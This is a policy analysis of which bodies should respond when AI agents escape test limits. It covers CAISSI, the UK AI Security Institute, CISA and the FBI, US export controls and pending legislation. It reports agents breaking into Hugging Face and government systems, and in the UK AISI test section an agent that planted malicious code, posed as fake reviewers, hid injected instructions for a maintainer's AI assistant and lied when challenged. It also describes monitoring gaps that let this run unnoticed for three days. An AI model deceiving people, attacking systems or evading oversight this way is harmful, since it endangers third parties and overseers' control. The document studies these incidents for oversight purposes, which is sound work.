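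The Mitiga executive complained in TechRadar that the practices mainly address developers. Under the practices, a developer should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", so a victim has to find and cancel any access the agent obtained on the victim's own systems. The victim may also have lost the evidence by the time it learns of the breach, because companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the executive. OpenAI notified Australia just inside that limit, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

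Practice 8 tells developers to notify victims and share transcripts with the victims' responders. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't make a developer follow them, and they don't name an official the victim can call if the developer stays silent. The executive advises victims to report to CISA, law enforcement, their industry's own channels and any platform the agent abused. He understandably doesn't list CAISSI, since a hospital or software maintainer that an agent has attacked isn't looking for a testing partner.

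### The export-control directive of June 2026

CAISSI's parent department has been far more willing to give orders. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

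The government had acted after another American company reported that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials feared this would let people use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other companies' models had it too. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that at least one security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive research, not a way around the safeguards.

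On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Access began to return the next day.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In this case it cited two provisions:

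- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet Commerce applied the requirement to foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as one, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, so calling this a release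 is a considerable stretch.

Commerce itself had taken a similar view. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form does not count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

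An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's powers. Commerce lifted the directive a week later.

#### Would this power suit a control incident?

Its main attraction is speed. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that the models were offline, although it disagreed with the decision. That response time would be useful to an agency trying to stop a misbehaving agent.

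But the power depends on foreigners having access to a model, not on what an agent is doing. OpenAI was running the Hugging Face agents itself. If Commerce had sent it the same letter on 12 July, OpenAI could have complied by taking foreign employees off the project and leaving the agents running. The power would fit best if an agent copied its own weights to a server abroad, which looks much more like an ordinary export. But a licence requirement imposed after that would not affect the copy.

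The directive was also too broad. It took two commercial models away from every user, including the organisations defending critical infrastructure that later regained Mythos 5, whereas a response to a control incident might need to stop only one test. The directive didn't help with the other response tasks either, because an export licence does not oblige a company to hand over logs or notify victims.

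Secrecy is another drawback. The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security warned that, without broader AI safety rules, one-off private directives might be the only tool Commerce has, leaving industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Other companies running similar agents need to know what went wrong so they can check their own.

Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic has an obvious interest in sounding reasonable, but a clear statute would also serve victims better than an export rule stretched beyond its purpose.

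### Could CAISSI lead the response?

The best argument for choosing CAISSI is that it already has the knowledge of models needed to find the cause of a control incident, as well as working relationships with the main developers. It may be easier for a testing centre to learn to run a duty desk than for a cyber agency to learn why a model cheats. With $100 million a year and a few experienced emergency managers, CAISSI could become reasonably good at both running the desk and investigating the models.

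The usual objection is that developers let the centre test their models voluntarily, and they might stop if it could use what it learned to shut them down. A developer that feared an order to halt would have good reason to share less and to have its lawyers review whatever it did share.

The events of June suggest that this objection is partly wrong. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, another developer said it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. Anthropic also kept talking, and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISSI's director joined the talks about restoring the company's models. The threat of an order evidently did not end cooperation and may have encouraged it.

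However, the objection is much stronger for incident reports, which a lead body would depend on, than for testing before release. A developer gains from having the government's support before a product launch, which it couldn't hide anyway. It can keep a near-miss inside its own test systems secret, and reporting one mostly causes it trouble. Congress could solve part of the problem by making reports compulsory and penalising developers that don't file them, but officials would still struggle to discover an incident that a developer chose to conceal.

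Other agencies both test and regulate. The Associated Press gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The comparison works less well for AI, because a crash tester needs only a car, while CAISSI needs developers to give it access to models that nobody outside the company can use. The centre would depend less on developers' goodwill if Congress gave it a legal right to that access, but FedScoop's accounts of the two bills that would make the centre permanent don't mention one.

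The centre's independence is also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

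The centre had stopped publishing its test reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. This counts against the centre whatever the reason, because publishing lessons is one of the six response tasks.

Victims abroad would have another reason to doubt CAISSI, because its official remit requires it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Australian officials whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached might reasonably wonder whether CAISSI would side with them or with OpenAI.

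CAISSI would therefore be a poor lead body even with a bigger budget, but any lead body should be able to get its help within hours. To provide that help, it needs a duty roster, an agreed way to receive evidence from CISA and victims, and a legal right to examine a model after an incident. A different body should have the power to order a halt, so that an engineer can report a near-miss to the centre without reporting it to the official who can shut down the project.

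## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI does much the same work as CAISSI, its American counterpart, on about eight times the budget. It has no more legal power over developers than CAISSI does. In July 2026 it also caused a control incident, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people on the internet. Its staff acted quickly once they noticed, but they then had to investigate themselves.

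### Money, staff and access to models

The government set up the institute in 2023 and promised it priority use of Britain's public AI supercomputers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would fund the institute for roughly two years at its current rate of about $80 million a year, so how far it can expand depends on how long the money has to last.

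| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office (technology department until July 2026) | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, before the extra £120 million | $10 million |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements; the US reportedly blocked access to new models in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

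The institute's access to models is less secure than its funding. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute partly confirmed this in a letter, writing that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said on 12 October that the government had spent weeks negotiating with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's access. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

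For incident response, this matters more than the budget. If a new American model misbehaved in Britain during such a gap, the institute would have plenty of researchers but no access to the model. The developer might well share it in an emergency, but the institute could not require it to.

### The test incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete a task, such as finding protected data. The institute's staff ran seven models a total of 122 times, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems, but it could reach the open internet to download tools. The staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking,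 to see the models' full capabilities.

The institute counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. The breakdown by model follows from its figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single campaign by one agent, and the runs influenced each other, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Mythos 5 takes such actions in about one run in five. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

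#### What the main agent did

In the worst episode, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words from its task. It found a real project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram of the episode from the institute's technical report.

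The agent then tried to get the change accepted. It opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. It also hid instructions in a bug report so that a maintainer's AI coding assistant might run the malicious code. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It planned to post support from the second account a few minutes later so that the two would not look coordinated.

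The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but this was partly luck. One suspicious user ran the code to see what it did, and the agent briefly gained access to that user's machine. The user had run the code in an isolated environment meant for dangerous files, but a less careful person might have lost control of a working computer.

#### Three days unnoticed, then one hour

The activity started on a Saturday. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI took ten days to find every version of the model behind the Hugging Face breach, although it had far more machines to search.

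The institute did less well in the three days before the alert. It had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran, and noticed the agent only because of a general security check. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026) against relying only on detection after the fact. He was speaking about the summer's incidents in general, but his warning applies well to the institute.

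The institute's explanation partly resembles what METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the limits. But other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task legitimately. The testers had not told the agents to leave real people alone because they had not thought it necessary.

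Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing filters. He has a point about the connection, and the institute admits it was too slow to reconsider this risk as models improved. But it says it had never seen an agent use social engineering against real people, so this form of attack was probably harder to predict than an attack of some kind.

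#### Who was told

The institute notified GitHub before publishing anything. GitHub suspended the account and confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of service, according to Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that compared the summer's incidents. The institute and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and contacted the users it had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation.

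The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. Its summary doesn't mention a report to the police or the NCSC. Narayan (2026) included the incident in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September.

### Should a tester investigate its own tests?

The institute had to judge its own conduct. It decided which of the agents' actions counted as unsanctioned and which parts of the technical report to redact. It was also negotiating with METR over what an outside review would cover. To its credit, it disclosed several embarrassing facts, including the faulty prompts. But it said it had surfaced the behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", which is too favourable a description because an agent spent up to three days deceiving strangers before anyone at the institute noticed.

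The conflict of interest would be more serious if the institute were investigating another organisation, such as OpenAI. OpenAI's test in July also involved weakened safeguards, tasks that agents could not complete and poor monitoring, and a lead body would have to decide whether the company had been careless. The institute had made similar choices the same month and called its own settings "common practice", so it could hardly criticise OpenAI without criticising itself. It would also have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it would want to test the company's next model.

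The public can't count on Parliament to make up for this either. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the Hugging Face breach meant for British policy and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She did not ask about the institute's incident, though the report on it had come out a month earlier. The committee may have raised it separately, but a public body's own accident should have been among the first things she asked about.

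The best reply is that the institute's expertise comes from running these tests. Its staff could review the agents' transcripts quickly because that is their regular work. They also knew how the challenge was supposed to work, which must have helped them recognise that the prompt was wrong. The government also learns things from testing with the filters off that it could not otherwise learn. For example, Narayan cited to Parliament the finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A tester that took no risks would have no conflict of interest, but it would soon know much less about dangerous models.

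This is a good reason to involve the institute in every serious investigation, but it doesn't show that the institute should lead them, especially when its own test caused the incident. Most people would want someone independent to explain a failure, even if those responsible for the work know it best.

The institute's expertise is also less useful when developers hold the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The institute could not have answered either question alone. The developers held the training records, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that the institute had only developer-supplied summaries of the models' reasoning, which it cautioned might not be faithful to the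 original.

METR, a nonprofit, was a sensible choice of outside reviewer, but Lowenstein Sandler also lists it as a reviewer of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, so it was due to check all three. Sharing a reviewer may make the findings easier to compare, but it leaves governments heavily dependent on an organisation that has no duty to review the next incident.

#### Japan's framework

Japan's AI Safety Institute has stayed out of incident response. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published in January, advises organisations that use AI. It covers how well an organisation can observe what its AI system is doing and how precisely it can control the system, for example by stopping one faulty function while the rest keeps working. It also proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge", an AI system that would identify the cause of a problem and choose the smallest effective response.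 This looks premature, because METR and Redwood Research found AI agents often unreliable at the easier job of reading transcripts. The institute also wants a network for sharing early warnings between organisations, but it doesn't say who would run it. Japan's approach avoids the conflict of interest because the institute doesn't have to judge anyone, but victims still have to find help elsewhere.

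### Who takes charge in the British government

British ministers set up the institute to inform them and gave it no command role. In a 2025 letter published by the UK Parliament, the minister then responsible said it would build a "scientific basis of evidence" to help policymakers keep the country safe. It is part of a government department and has no statutory powers. It gets its models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News notes, and it cannot order a company to produce logs or stop an agent.

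Britain has general arrangements that come close to giving each kind of emergency a lead body. Under the lead government department rule, the department that handles a subject in normal times also leads the response when something goes badly wrong. The Cabinet Office names these departments in advance for different kinds of emergency and can decide if the choice is unclear. In the most serious cases, ministers meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee.

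The rule works best when responsibilities are stable, and in July 2026 the government rearranged them. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), an official fact sheet of 22 July, announced the break-up of the technology department. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, online safety and telecoms to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and science policy to the business department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had considered the old department sensible because it kept related subjects together. The AI Security Institute's agents began attacking GitHub users three days after the announcement.

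The rule now seems to point to the Cabinet Office for AI. But an agent that breaks into a network also creates a cyber incident, and DCMS has a cyber minister. In October Narayan announced that DCMS, the NCSC and the institute would work together on "robust ways" to respond to and contain agent incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also said that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a programme to strengthen defences against cyber-attacks, including those that use AI. Each body has a reasonable claim to part of the work, but a joint project leaves it unclear which of them would respond if a hospital called for help.

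#### Emergency powers

Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires bodies such as councils, police forces and ambulance services to plan for emergencies and share information, but it doesn't place those duties on AI developers. Part 2 allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law isn't enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them.

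In principle, ministers could use such regulations to make a British data centre switch off an agent that was disabling hospitals, but not one that was harassing a few programmers, because the damage would be too small. Even the Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified. Ministers are also reluctant to use these powers, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they chose to ask Parliament for a separate law instead. The act is therefore a last resort for catastrophes, and most control incidents so far have been far less serious.

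#### The National Cyber Security Centre

Most British organisations would call the NCSC about a serious intrusion. It advises victims on containing an attack, warns others who may be exposed and coordinates the technical response to major cyber incidents. The police pursue the criminals, and regulators impose any fines. The NCSC has experience of round-the-clock incident response, which the institute lacks, and would have been a natural source of help if the GitHub campaign had succeeded.

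The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which gives it access to secret information about hostile states and criminal groups. This information is less useful when no person is behind the attack, although it could help establish that quickly. GCHQ is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public would have to rely on whatever lessons the NCSC chose to publish. The NCSC cannot compel a developer to hand over a transcript or stop an agent, so putting it in charge would not close the gap in legal authority.

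### Calls for a regulator, and the government's position

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Narayan's statement to Parliament a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI. A single regulator could at least give victims one body to turn to, with the power to demand evidence. But making the institute that regulator would put its voluntary access to models at risk. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate, because it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow.

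Narayan moved closer to new legislation in his October speech. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said an attack like the Australian Medicare breach was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, rather than propose a new AI bill. The amendments would cover "loss-of-control" risks, the reporting of serious incidents and near-misses, and reviews of what went wrong.

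Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the government was only considering these measures. She said the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The duty to report might also apply only to operators of essential services, who would usually be the victims.

That last limit would be a serious flaw. In the institute's own incident, neither the volunteers who maintained the project, nor Anthropic, nor the institute would have had a duty to report anything. A hospital would have to report a break-in it noticed, but the developer whose agent caused it would not. According to Lowenstein Sandler, none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had detected the intrusion on its own, so a duty on victims alone would not have led to a report in any of those cases.

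The bill could eventually provide some power to halt an agent. As introduced in November 2025, it would let ministers give directions to the companies it regulates, including large data centres, when national security requires it. This might be enough to stop a dangerous agent running in Britain. It would do little about an agent that OpenAI was running in the United States, because a British minister would still have to ask for it to be stopped.

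The Cabinet Office is probably the best placed of the existing British bodies to lead. It already coordinates other departments in a crisis, and it can call on the institute for knowledge of the models and on the NCSC for help with the intrusion. But since July it has also been responsible for the institute's tests. If another of those tests goes wrong, a different department should lead the response, and the government should choose that department in advance.

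## CISA and the FBI: treating the incident as a cyber incident

An American company that finds an intruder in its network would normally call the FBI, CISA or both, before anyone knew whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign spy or an AI agent that had left its test. The two agencies have a head start over the testing institutes because victims already know them and the agencies have rules for dividing the work. But those rules are based on the assumption that a person is behind most attacks, and neither agency has clear powers over a developer whose agent broke in unprompted.

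### How Directive 41 divides the work

President Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (July 2016), usually known as PPD-41, splits the response to a significant cyber incident into three parts that run at the same time.

| Part of the response | Lead agency | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Collect evidence, identify the attacker, link related incidents, disrupt the threat |
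| Asset response | Homeland Security Department, now through CISA | Help victims protect and restore their systems, find others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyse trends, fill gaps in knowledge, help weaken adversaries |

An explanation that Government Technology reprinted compares a cyber incident to arson, with the asset responders as the firefighters, which makes the FBI roughly the arson investigator. In a control incident, responders still have to contain the damage, but there may be no attacker, only a company that left a dangerous AI system running.

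An agent's break-in clearly falls within the directive, which covers any event on or through a computer network that jeopardises systems or the information on them, whoever caused it. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, public confidence or public safety. The Hugging Face breach is a borderline case, since it injured nobody but gave the agents deep access to a platform that many developers rely on.

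None of the three agencies fully leads the response, because each is responsible only for its own part. They can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to work together on a significant incident, but this gives none of them command over the others. Policy decisions go to a separate Cyber Response Group, which reports to the National Security Council through a presidential adviser. The president is therefore the only official responsible for the whole response, and also has other duties.

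Under one of the directive's general principles, the first federal agency to learn of a cyber incident must quickly tell the other relevant agencies. This would partly connect the two reporting routes in the October practices, because CAISSI would have to pass a developer's report of a break-in to CISA and the FBI. The principle would not require CAISSI to pass on a report of an unauthorised payment if officials decided that no cyber incident had occurred.

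The other principle is less helpful. Officials "generally will defer to affected entities" when deciding whether to notify other companies and the public. That protects a victim's privacy, but a company whose agent caused the incident can also be an affected entity, and it has an interest in who hears about it. In July the agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI could have claimed the same deference as Hugging Face.

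The directive probably still stands, since such directives generally remain in force until a president replaces them. Trump's first administration relied on it in December 2020, when agencies formed a coordination group after the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which gives more detailed procedures for carrying out the directive, also dates from 2016. CISA published a draft revision for comment in December 2024, and the 2016 version presumably applies until a final one replaces it. A president could add control incidents to either document without waiting for Congress, but this would not give any agency new powers over developers.

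### What CISA can handle

CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year as the Trump administration cut the agency, but it is still many times larger than CAISSI. Its leadership is less settled. Nick Andersen was acting director in June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). Chris Butera was acting cybersecurity chief in November. House appropriators receive quarterly briefings on the agency's budget and staffing.

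CISA began preparing for AI incidents fairly early. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies, talking through an imagined incident in each. In January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The playbook mainly concerned attacks on AI systems, a reasonable priority at the time. CISA's next large step on misbehaving agents was the October 2026 document it wrote with NIST and the NSA.

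CISA's daily work now includes intrusions that AI agents carry out for human attackers. On 30 November, MeriTalk reports, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which use language models to automate parts of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though CISA did not give a number. The FBI had warned about one of these frameworks, ARTEX, two weeks earlier.

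CISA believes the frameworks change how fast attackers work and how many targets they reach, but not what they do. If so, much of its advice should also work against an agent that nobody is directing. CISA tells organisations to keep logs on a separate, tamper-protected system, watch for sudden bursts of activity, and decide in advance who may cut off an attack. The last step is especially useful because there is little time to find a manager once an attack begins. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after first infecting a machine.

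We can learn less from the alert about whether CISA could find the cause of a control incident. When a criminal uses an agent to break in, responders can usually treat the agent as a fast hacking tool and ignore how its developer trained it. But Wijk and colleagues had to study the agents' reasoning to explain the Hugging Face breach. To do the same, CISA would need CAISSI's help and the transcripts, which only the developer has.

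On 9 November CISA introduced a longer reporting form that uses standard terms for attackers' techniques, so that analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) lists questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. For control incidents, it would also help to ask victims about signs of a test, such as an intruder searching for the answers to a puzzle.

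### Orders for federal agencies only

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory cybersecurity instructions, but only to federal civilian agencies. The directives do not apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the states or private companies.

These powers would have helped somewhat when OpenAI's agents probed federal websites. CISA could have ordered the agencies running those sites to fix a weakness or disconnect a server. It could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents, so they could have kept trying other websites while CISA defended them one at a time. The agents also reportedly scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright. CISA has no authority over that website.

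### The reporting rule and the developer's place in it

Congress tried to improve CISA's view of the private sector in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But these duties take effect only when CISA issues a final rule, and it has repeatedly missed its deadlines.

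CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and held public meetings on it in June 2026, after a partial government shutdown delayed them. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November. Lawyers expect the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA under its existing rules, and everyone else reports voluntarily. So although the October practices tell developers to make the reports the law requires, developers usually don't have to report to CISA yet.

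CISA estimated that the proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Most are companies too large to count as small businesses, but some organisations, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors, are covered whatever their size. Covered organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. CISA would gain the power to subpoena information, and the government could enforce the rule in court, as an industry executive explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

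The final rule may be narrower than the draft. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expect the June meetings to hint at what CISA will change. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and complained that companies already face too many reporting rules. He wanted CIRCIA to replace them, so he would probably not welcome a separate form for misbehaving agents.

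#### Does a developer have to report its own agent?

CIRCIA would probably not require OpenAI to report an incident in which its agent breaks into someone else's systems. OpenAI would very likely count as a covered company, since information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and OpenAI is not a small business. But National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the duty begins when a company "experiences" an incident that jeopardises a system or its information without lawful authority. On a natural reading, Hugging Face experienced the July breach and OpenAI caused it. A legal alert from the firm Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), likewise describes companies reporting "when they become victims".

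A "significant third-party compromise" can make an incident serious enough to report, as a victim's lawyer might point out, but only if the company has already experienced the incident. The 2022 act also uses the word "experienced", so CISA probably can't extend the reporting duty to the source of an incident unless Congress changes the law.

OpenAI might still have had to report the damage to its own systems. Between 5 and 7 July it found that agents had taken over one of its internal servers. If the rule had been in force and this had counted as a substantial incident, CISA would have received a report by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that one rebuilt server was not substantial, or that agents the company itself was running did not act "without lawful authority". CISA could settle both points in its guidance, which would be an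 easy way to get earlier warnings.

### The FBI and the problem of intent

The FBI has stronger investigative powers than any other body considered so far. It can seek search warrants and work with prosecutors to subpoena records, so it would not need the developer's consent, which METR and Redwood Research relied on. But these are powers for investigating crimes, and a control incident may not be a crime.

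The main federal hacking law, the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorization, according to Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, sees no sign that the developers told their agents to enter anyone's network. He thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the break-ins intentional on the companies' part.

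A prosecutor might try to use the agent's intent instead, since its written reasoning may contain an explicit plan to break in. Raj expects courts to be reluctant to attribute that intent to the company. Dickinson Wright notes that a leading statement of American agency law treats a computer program as merely an instrument of the person using it. That makes it harder for a company to blame its agent, but also harder for a prosecutor to use the agent's intent against the company, because an instrument legally has no intent.

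Recklessness is a more promising basis for a case. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to someone who keeps a tiger without locking the cage. But the hacking act punishes reckless damage only by someone who entered the computer intentionally, so it may not cover a company that was careless about whether its agent would break in at all.

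The FBI's position is strongest at the start, when nobody knows what happened. On 16 July Hugging Face had an intruder and no suspect, which is an ordinary reason to open a criminal investigation. The legal grounds for demanding the transcripts weakened once OpenAI explained that nobody had ordered the attack, which was also when outsiders most needed to see the transcripts.

The government has also shown little interest in prosecuting developers over such incidents. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau should pursue people who build rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". Applied strictly, this standard would exclude every control incident, because by definition nobody instructed the agent to misbehave. The FBI had not announced any investigation when the Associated Press reported his remarks. Attorney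 General Todd Blanche took a broader position, saying his department would investigate anyone connected with AI who broke criminal law.

An executive order of 2 June similarly directs prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers. Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* (2026) suggests that identity fraud law may suit attacks with little direct human involvement, because it covers false credentials. But its example is a user who picks a target and lets an AI system attack it, so there is still a person with criminal intent, however little they do afterwards.

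Victims can sue without proving that anyone meant harm. At a panel in October, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that negligence law could provide a starting point (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Victims would need to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused an injury the law recognises. Suing is a realistic way to recover costs, but it is far too slow to help in an emergency.

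### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would change the mental state that prosecutors have to prove.

- An operator would be liable under the hacking act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
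- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence.

OpenAI would have faced serious legal risk in July, since it was both operator and developer. It knew that its models could hack because the test was measuring their ability to do so, and it had switched off some of their safeguards. Its best defence would probably be that isolating the test was a reasonable safeguard, although agents had already escaped that isolation at least once.

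It is unclear whose recklessness would make an operator liable. In MeriTalk's description of the bill, the agent "recklessly" causes the damage, so a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. Hawley's own account is easier to apply. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". Congress would need to make clear that it means recklessness by whoever deploys the agent.

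The developers' standard is more controversial, because "had reason to know" could make a person a criminal for something they never realised. Participants in the October panel warned against automatically assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. But Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". That threat would make them take the risk more seriously, but it might also discourage them from reporting near-misses, since each report would help to prove that they knew what their agents could do. A partial solution would be to bar prosecutors from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that filed it, provided the company reported promptly.

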